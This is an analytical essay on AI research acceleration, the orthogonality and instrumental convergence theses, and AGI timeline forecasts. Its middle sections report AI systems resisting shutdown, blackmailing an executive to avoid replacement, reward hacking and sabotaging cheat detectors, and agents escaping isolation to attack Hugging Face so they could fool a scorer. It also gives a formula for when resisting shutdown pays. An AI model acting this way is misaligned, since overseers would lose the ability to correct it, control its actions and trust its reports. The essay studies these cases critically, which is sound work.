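Suppose a company's research effort has been growing steadily, and AI assistants then double it once. Progress is at first twice as fast as before the assistants arrived, but the extra research uses up the easier ideas sooner. By the time the company's normal growth has doubled its effort again, progress is 1.33 times as fast as before they arrived, and after another doubling it is 1.14 times as fast. Someone who measured the rate soon after the assistants arrived would see a large acceleration, even though no feedback was involved.

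AI assistants keep improving rather than making a single jump. But a measurement such as 1.9 is compatible with either strong or weak feedback, because it does not determine r or φ. A forecaster needs to know how much more research each improvement in AI makes possible, and how much research the next improvement will take.

The cleanest way to measure φ would be for a company to randomly assign projects to teams with this year's model, last year's model or none, hold their computing power fixed, and compare how much they improved a model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that METR would find even a comparison of the same researchers with and without AI extremely informative. Such trials have become hard to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that when METR tried to repeat its study of programmers, selection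 made the results unreliable, because people who expected a lot from AI did not want to work without it. Comparing only this year's model with last year's would avoid much of this problem, because nobody would have to work without AI.

To estimate r, researchers need yearly records of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability, and of the staff, AI labour and experiments that produced each reduction. Leading companies have most of these records. Publishing the breakdown of progress that Anthropic removed from METR's report would be a good start, and OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to report indicators of this kind.

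Even without the records, outsiders will learn something by continuing to watch the same index. If Anthropic's progress stays at about twice its old rate through 2027 while its models become much better at research, the feedback is weak. If progress reaches four times the old rate and then eight, without faster growth in staff or computing power, the loop is sustaining itself, at least until r falls.

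## What intelligence implies about goals

Companies that automate their own research could end up with AI far more capable than the people who built it. What such AI would do depends on its goals as well as its abilities. Claim 5 of the core argument, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Defenders of the core argument combine this thesis with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would often have reason to do the same things to achieve them, such as acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and protecting their goals from change.

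### Almost any goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its usual form. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will find effective ways to lose. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

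Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom replies with an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan very well without understanding them. The reply works only because Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out wisdom.

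In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to do as well as possible across all computable environments. AIXI would pursue whatever reward its designer specified. No real computer could run it, so Armstrong also argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals.

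These arguments establish a possibility claim. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his later book, also stresses that he writes about what "could be" programmed. We therefore can't infer from the thesis which goals future AI will actually have.

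### Why different goals can lead to similar behaviour

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea behind instrumental convergence before Bostrom named it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a chess-playing robot. Being switched off is a terrible outcome by the robot's own standard, because it would play no more chess. He predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

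The reasoning is simple enough to write down. Suppose that an agent will achieve its goal with probability p if it keeps running, and that the goal will be achieved anyway with probability q if someone switches it off. Resisting lowers the chance of shutdown by s, but has a cost c, measured in the same units. The agent then has a reason to resist when

s(p − q) > c.

Say a robot has an 80% chance of winning its match if it stays on and no chance if it is shut down. If resisting cuts the chance of shutdown from 100% to 50%, it raises the chance of a win from 0 to 40% (0.5 × 0.8). If an identical robot would take over and win just as often, resisting gains nothing. An agent that also placed a high value on obeying its operators would lose a lot by resisting. So the reason to resist depends on the agent's goals and situation, and a robot that doesn't know it has an off switch can't act on that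 reason.

Omohundro also argued that a self-improving AI would gradually find and remove all its inconsistencies. For example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles. The expected utility theorem says that agents whose preferences avoid such traps behave as if they were maximising the average value of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to end up behaving this way.

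But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will have ambitions in the outside world, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018. A robot that twitches forever is a perfect maximiser if its function gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. Bostrom also notes that an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to get rid of them.

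Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence is more cautious. He claims that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, and gaining intelligence, better technology and more resources. The claim applies only to agents that pursue goals effectively. His most dramatic case, an AI that colonises the universe to calculate more digits of pi, also assumes that the AI has no serious rivals and that expansion takes few resources. He admits that we do not fully understand what an agent would do if it thought other powerful agents might exist.

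### From the two theses to a forecast

Neither thesis implies that AI will take power from humanity. A forecast of that outcome needs further premises:

- Someone builds AI that could win a conflict with people.
- The AI pursues long-term goals in the outside world, and does not simply finish a task and stop.
- Its developers fail to give it goals that are compatible with human control.
- Taking power serves its goals better than cooperating or trading with us.
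- People don't notice the danger in time, or can't stop it.

Bostrom accepts that people might arrange things so that an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would do best by helping them. He warns that its behaviour would change at once if it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity. This warning applies to an AI with no other goals. Most of the disagreement is about whether developers would build anything similar, which depends on their training methods.

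### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker objects that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that being smart is different from wanting something. Humans got their competitiveness from natural selection, and he saw no reason for an engineered machine to have it. He repeated the objection in his open letter to Alexander, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

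Bostrom agrees about the difference, which is what the orthogonality thesis asserts. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge like hunger. People file tax returns without any passion for it, because failing to file would get in the way of other things they want. An AI could seek power for the same kind of reason. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that those who fear AI have long said it could kill us without malice. So Pinker's charge does not apply, at least to Bostrom.

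Pinker's better argument is that sensible engineers wouldn't build a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. They would test the machine, limit it and give it more than one goal. But this relies on the engineers being careful, and in the same letter, according to IT之家, Pinker admitted that he had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly.

### Goals that come from training

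A related objection is that an AI gets its goals from training, not from a random draw over all possible goals. Bostrom pictures human minds as a tiny cluster in a vast space of possible minds, but the size of that space doesn't tell us which part a training method will reach. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and developers then train them to be helpful. A model made this way seems much more likely to end up with something like human concerns than with the goal of counting grains of sand.

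In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, reply that developers don't get what they train for. They describe AI as grown rather than designed. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but they don't choose its goals and can't identify them by inspecting the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, and they evolved a taste for sweet food because it provided energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy, and contraception, which allows sex without reproduction. Likewise, an AI trained to please users might come to value something that merely accompanied pleased users during training. Once it was powerful enough, it could get more of that thing without us.

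The comparison with evolution shows that good results in training do not guarantee the intended goal, but it doesn't show how often the goal will be wrong or how badly. Unlike evolution, developers can try to anticipate failures, question a model, look for strange behaviour and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares's best answer is that no test can safely reproduce a situation in which an AI could really take over, so a system might behave well in every test and differently in that situation. This is a serious reason for doubt, including about any claim to know what the system would do.

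The book concludes, far more confidently, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. In a hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a string of thought experiments instead. He also says the authors believe superintelligence is inevitable. That is unfair, because they wrote the book to persuade governments to prevent it, and the title's claim is conditional.

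### Whether capable AI has to be a maximiser

An AI with a modest goal might still keep acquiring resources, although many critics think modest aims remove the danger. Bostrom considered an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to check the count, because each check would slightly raise its confidence. He added that it would do this only if nothing else it could do had a higher expected value. An AI that also cared a little about electricity bills, for example, would stop checking fairly soon.

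Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training makes systems persistent whether or not anyone intends it, because persistent systems succeed more often. They cite a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's model o1. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found an unsecured way to start it and made it output the answer on startup. Companies want AI that gets round obstacles, since customers won't pay much for an agent that gives up at the first error message. Developers will therefore probably build determined agents, but a determined agent can still have limits, just as a good lawyer fights hard for a client without bribing the judge.

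### What experiments have found

Researchers can now test some of these ideas on real systems. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, asked language models to solve a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down once they requested another problem. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. With later models and different wording, the rate was as high as 97%.

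Senthooran Rajamanoharan and a colleague at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had also been told to finish the problems. When they told OpenAI's models that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that some models still resisted under clearer instructions. A strong tendency to finish tasks explains these results better than a general wish to survive does.

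Also in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The scenario seems contrived, and the researchers designed it to leave few other options. Claude blackmailed the executive much more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than when it wrote that it was a test (7%).

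Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how such behaviour might arise from training. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating could earn a full reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage software meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour went away. So the effects of a flawed reward depended partly on what cheating meant in the text the model had learned from.

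### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved similarly in a test that was not designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a system they shared. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

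Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they expected the scorer to check the records of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked another company to find ways to fool the scorer or falsify the records. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

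In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the incident was even more "exactly what has been predicted" than he had thought possible. Much of it fits instrumental convergence. The agents used Hugging Face's computers as a means to an end, not out of hostility to the company. Omohundro had also warned in his talk that a chess robot told to maximise its internal count of wins might change the count instead of playing chess.

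Self-preservation fits less well at first sight. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the group by running experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. Some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. Under the inequality above, an agent has no reason to protect itself if others can achieve the same goal without it, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* makes an exception to the usual drives for an AI that gives way to a stronger one with the same goals. But a theory that is compatible with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice gets less credit for predicting either.

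The AI expert Jerry Kaplan gave a sceptical account in an interview with Mounk. He blamed a badly designed test, pointed out that the thousand agents were copies of one program with its usual safety controls turned off, and denied that they had goals of their own. He is right that OpenAI was responsible for the test. But a poor barrier explains how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them then attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage that a commenter quotes under LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

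OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to a short period around the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the investigators had too many records to read, so they relied on AI to analyse most of them, and that Wijk called this AI "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The cause also remains unsettled. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

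### What early theory did not foresee

Chess programs now play far better than any human, but unlike the chess player in Omohundro's example, none of them resists being switched off. They search for good moves and have no representation of the computer they run on or its power supply. Great skill at a goal is therefore not enough to produce Omohundro's "drives", which also require a system that understands its own situation.

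The bigger surprise was how well language models understand people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined telling an AI to make us smile and finding that it had paralysed our faces into permanent grins. A current language model given that instruction would probably tell a joke. In 2022 OpenAI used human ratings to train a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of the original, which was more than a hundred times larger. Bostrom had also expected it to be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than human-like values. But developers built the first general-purpose systems by training them on human writing, and nobody knows how to give one of these systems counting sand as its only goal.

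Defenders of the theory dispute that this was a failure. When Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely solved the problem of getting human judgement into a machine, Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what we want, and that the difficulty is making it care. Bostrom had said the same about the AI that paralyses our faces. This fairly answers the charge that they thought a superintelligence would be stupid. But they didn't predict that AI would understand our intentions well while it was still too weak to be dangerous. That early understanding gives developers years to practise making AI act on those intentions.

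That practice has had some success. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, trained o3 to follow rules against acting covertly. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers warned that some of the improvement came from the trained model recognising more often that it was being tested. segyges, in *Against Doom and Pause AI*, quotes one writer who now thinks that aligning agents like today's is "actually fairly straightforward". The Hugging Face attack makes that hard to accept for agents under pressure to pass a test, although most people who use these models get roughly what they meant to ask for.

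### Whether the evidence confirms the theory

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the theory is right / its probability if the rival is right).

Suppose that some AI agents would have a 90% chance of breaking rules to finish a task if instrumental convergence were true, and an 80% chance if a rival explanation were true. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise their confidence in instrumental convergence from 50% to only about 53% after seeing agents break the rules.

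A rival explanation is that language models may be imitating the many stories in their training data in which a computer refuses to be turned off. A variation on the blackmail experiment supports this. The researchers told the models that their replacement would pursue the same goals equally well, which makes p and q equal and removes the instrumental reason to resist. Some models still resorted to blackmail. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this, so they were either imitating something or had come to value their own survival for its own sake.

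Imitation is a poor explanation of the Hugging Face attack, where the agents spent days on technical work to understand a scorer. Flawed rewards explain it better. If training rewards a model whenever a computer marks its answer as correct, the model may learn to get the mark by any available means. This explanation only partly competes with instrumental convergence, since it explains where a goal came from and instrumental convergence explains what an agent would do to achieve it. The orthogonality thesis allows for nearly any goal, including this one, so observing such a goal hardly tests the thesis.

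Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who fear AI have no standard argument that critics could answer. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and are answering people who say its work will destroy the world. But their title points to a real problem, because no result could count against the theory if its supporters take bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as a sign that the AI is biding its time.

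The evidence bears most directly on the third premise behind a forecast of disempowerment, that developers will fail to give AI the goals they intend. Developers do fail some of the time, even with the best-funded models. The failures so far have mostly been narrow, such as models going to excessive lengths to pass tests, and nobody has shown that a current model has an ambition that persists from one task to the next. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers found a model that pursued the same unintended goal across unrelated tasks, and did so more carefully when it had a real chance of success.

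## Turning the argument into dates

None of the evidence about AI's goals helps much with timing. All five claims of the core argument could be true in a world that builds AGI in 2028 and in one that builds it in 2300. To get a year, a forecaster has to add a measure of progress, a threshold on that measure at which the event happens, and a rule for extending past growth into the future. If the measure doubles at a steady pace, the calculation is short:

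time until the event = log₂(threshold / present level) × doubling time.

The wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so the threshold matters less than it seems to. A forecaster who sets it a thousand times too high adds only about ten doublings, or five years if the measure doubles every six months. But an error in the doubling time affects every doubling, so assuming a year instead of six months makes the whole wait twice as long.

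### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report estimating when somebody could afford the computing power to train a transformative AI. She warned that her numbers were "very much in flux", but the report became the most influential forecast of its kind.

The human brain is the one working example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's summary of the report sets out six ways of doing this, which she called anchors:

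| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
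| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

For the three neural networks, Cotra first estimated how many operations a network as powerful as the brain would perform in each second of experience. She then estimated how many examples a network of that size would need to learn from. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the network was an improvement. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Roughly,

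training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

Cotra then estimated when anyone could pay for this. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

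A simplified version of the calculation gets close to her answer. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above that. Growth of 2.5-fold a year adds 0.4 orders of magnitude, so the gap would close in about 29 years, in 2049. Cotra's full calculation combined all the anchors and allowed for faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later. It gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100.

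At the same rate of growth, the lifetime anchor would give a date of 2033 and the evolution anchor 2065. The dates are only 32 years apart, even though the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion in computation.

### Yudkowsky's objection, and six years of data

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole method was unsound. How much computation an AI needs depends on how much its designers know, so in his view the brain's computation was no better a guide than its power consumption of 20 watts. Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI for about 2010. He was right about when supercomputers would reach his estimate of the brain's speed, but nobody knew how to turn that speed into intelligence. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late, because he expected researchers to look for a way to build AGI with less computation rather than wait thirty years until they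 could afford more.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviews the forecast, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so she in effect predicted the boom in data centres. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. Largely for this reason, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected for that period.

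Correcting only the figure for algorithms changes the result of the simplified calculation from 2049 to 2035. 10.7-fold annual growth from the start would give 2031. Crox got 2030 when he put the new figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson.

The 30% came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure because she thought researchers could improve algorithms for narrow, well-defined tasks more easily than those for a transformative system. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be found. She had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other major one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also noticed that she had entered such inputs as single values, which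 made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance of a transformative system arriving by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050 but has so far been wrong about the reason. No new approach has replaced training large neural networks. Yudkowsky had suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models descended from that design have gone much further, although they also use training methods that GPT-3 lacked.

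Still, AGI has not arrived, so nobody has yet shown that 2052 was wrong. When Alexander calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late, he is comparing it with newer forecasts. The data of the past six years tested her growth rates but not her anchors, and nobody will know whether 3 × 10³⁴ operations was a good guess until someone builds the system. Forecasters have been placing AI about thirty years away for decades, and Cotra's median was too. Yudkowsky worried that with so many uncertain inputs, a forecaster can adjust one to offset another without noticing, until the answer sounds reasonable.

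### From the length of a task to a year

METR's time horizon avoids the brain altogether. METR collects tasks, most of them in programming, and times skilled people as they do them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Repeating this for models released over several years gives a trend that a forecaster can extend.

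Suppose that a model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and that the threshold is 2,000 hours, about one working year. The threshold is 125 times the horizon, which is almost exactly seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, as it has since about 2024, seven doublings take 28 months. At 7 months per doubling, the average over a longer period, they take 49 months. Counting from mid-2026, the faster rate gives late 2028 and the slower rate gives the summer of 2030.

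No measurement determines where a forecaster should put the threshold. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the same 2025 forecast, chose ten years and six weeks of human work, respectively. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take about two years at the faster pace and almost four at the slower one. A low threshold could be enough because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces, so an AI might automate research without ever doing a one-year task. One reason to set it higher is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end, so a long horizon on them might correspond to a much shorter one in a real job.

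The extrapolation so far assumes that AI does nothing to speed up its own development. A simple way to include such help is to make each doubling take 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings, starting at 4 months, then take 21 months instead of 28. This assumption soon affects the forecast more than the data do, because the shrinking durations add up to only 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, even over infinitely many doublings.

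### AI 2027 and the curve behind it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. Alexander helped write this month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. In the story, a company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, an AI that does the programming in AI research about thirty times as fast as people and much more cheaply. Superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The authors published a model to support their claim that this timeline was plausible, though none of them thought 2027 was the median date.

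In the simpler version of the model, AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time in 2025, and the length of the tasks it could complete at that rate would double in the first 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and about the same to a curve with a constant doubling time. They then sped up both curves to allow for AI's help with research.

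A computational physicist writing as titotal criticized the code in detail that June. On the first curve, all the doublings together take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite, whatever the starting value or threshold. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the single most likely date was still in 2026. Since the model can give this answer for an AI with barely any ability, much of its result comes from the shape of the curve. The original code allowed no uncertainty about the 10%, and titotal found the arguments for that figure weak.

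He also ran the model backwards. Its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that research had become about two-thirds faster since 2022, while Jurkovic estimated the speedup from AI at between 3% and 30%. Finally, titotal drew six curves that a forecaster could defend as fitting METR's few data points. The forecasts from these curves ranged from a superhuman coder in less than a year to none ever.

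Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid him $500 for the mistakes he had found and promised to correct most of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they asked what better model people should use to plan their lives. He advised choosing plans that would work across a very wide range of futures. That is sensible where such plans exist, but a student deciding whether to spend eight years training for a profession has to guess when AI will be able to do the job.

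Others defended the authors, saying they already held their beliefs for many reasons and used the equations only as a check. If so, titotal's critique does not undermine those beliefs, but the model was never much evidence for them. Lifland revised the model, partly by treating the 10% as uncertain, and his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from about 2028 to 2030.

### Grading the scenario and moving the dates

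The scenario's authors later graded its predictions for 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario reaches its superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, arriving in March 2028. In August the authors revised the figure to 70–90%, which gives a date between mid-2027 and early 2028.

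These grades are useful because the authors wrote down their predictions in advance. But they graded their own predictions, and the ones for 2025 cover the part of the story before AI speeds up research very much. A forecaster could get all of those right and still be wrong about the explosion that comes later in the story.

The group has also changed its dates several times, along with its milestones. One milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A higher one, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

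| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 dates were later than those in the scenario, mainly because, in a new model, AI helped research less before it could fully automate coding. By April METR had measured longer horizons, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his threshold from a three-year horizon to a one-year one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, the lower threshold is reached a little over six months sooner.

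In August the group added a method that doesn't use time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The new method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

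The threshold is easier to defend here, but present uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4, whereas METR's trials had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because of who had agreed to take part. If the true value were 1.2, the same calculation would give May 2029. The August update described it as somewhat encouraging that this method, the time horizon and a third method based on company revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

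The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the study to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had been around the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

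### Good updating or an oversensitive model

Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland then moved his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher by about three years, and METR's report was the biggest reason.

One can see this as good forecasting. The group publishes its probabilities, defines its milestones and explains each change. In 2025 it moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so an outsider could not have predicted the direction of the next revision. Revisions should be unpredictable in this way, because a forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month ought to raise it now.

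Large revisions are not a fault in themselves either, and there is a way to check whether they are too large. If a forecaster starts at probability p and always responds correctly to evidence, the squares of all her changes, up to the day the outcome is known, should add up on average to

p(1 − p).

For a starting probability of 20%, that is 0.16. Suppose she moves from 20% to 10%, then to 30% and 60%, and the event happens, which takes the probability to 100%. The squares of the four changes are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.30. We can't tell from one total whether she overreacted, because some questions bring more surprises than others. If her totals averaged 0.30 over a hundred questions that all started at 20%, we would know she was overreacting. The AI Futures Project has too few settled forecasts for anyone to run this test on it.

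The less favourable interpretation is that the model depends on quantities nobody can measure well. In December the dates moved later because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI helps research, and in November they moved earlier because METR's estimate of that help was much higher. METR was very unsure how much of the overall speed-up came from AI. If the overall speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would probably be much smaller than 1.7.

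The 4% is also evidence against the old model. If a rival model had given the same result a 20% chance, the odds should shift fivefold towards the rival. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong but have not settled why. One of their new estimates still uses that model, but keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's figure. Its median is February 2027, but it relies on the small share of simulations that predicted the surprise, and those may be badly wrong in other ways. When they also required a plausible speed-up for May 2026, the date moved later again. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of these is a simplified version of the old model, and several of the others use Anthropic's own figures.

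On balance, the group was right to move its dates after METR's report, and its earlier forecasts were too narrow, as Cotra's had been. Both sets of forecasts put too little probability on growth rates far from the best guess. A date that can shift by three years after a single study is a poor basis for a plan that works only if the date is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several scenarios and decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. One of their examples is AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks.

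### Why expert surveys give later dates

AI researchers still give much later dates in surveys than the AI Futures Project does. In the 2023 survey described in the first section, the medians were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey assigned respondents randomly to one question or the other, so the 69-year gap comes from the difference between the questions. The second question concerns machines replacing people in every occupation, which depends on costs, laws and customers as well as on the machines' ability.

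Alexander's forecasts in *My AI Opinions* show the same effect within one person's views. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. His median for AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years after AGI, and his median for AI actually doing half of those knowledge-work jobs is ten years after AGI. Adding the medians, which is only approximately correct, gives 2034, 2038 and 2044 for three events that a headline writer might call "the arrival of AGI".

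| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
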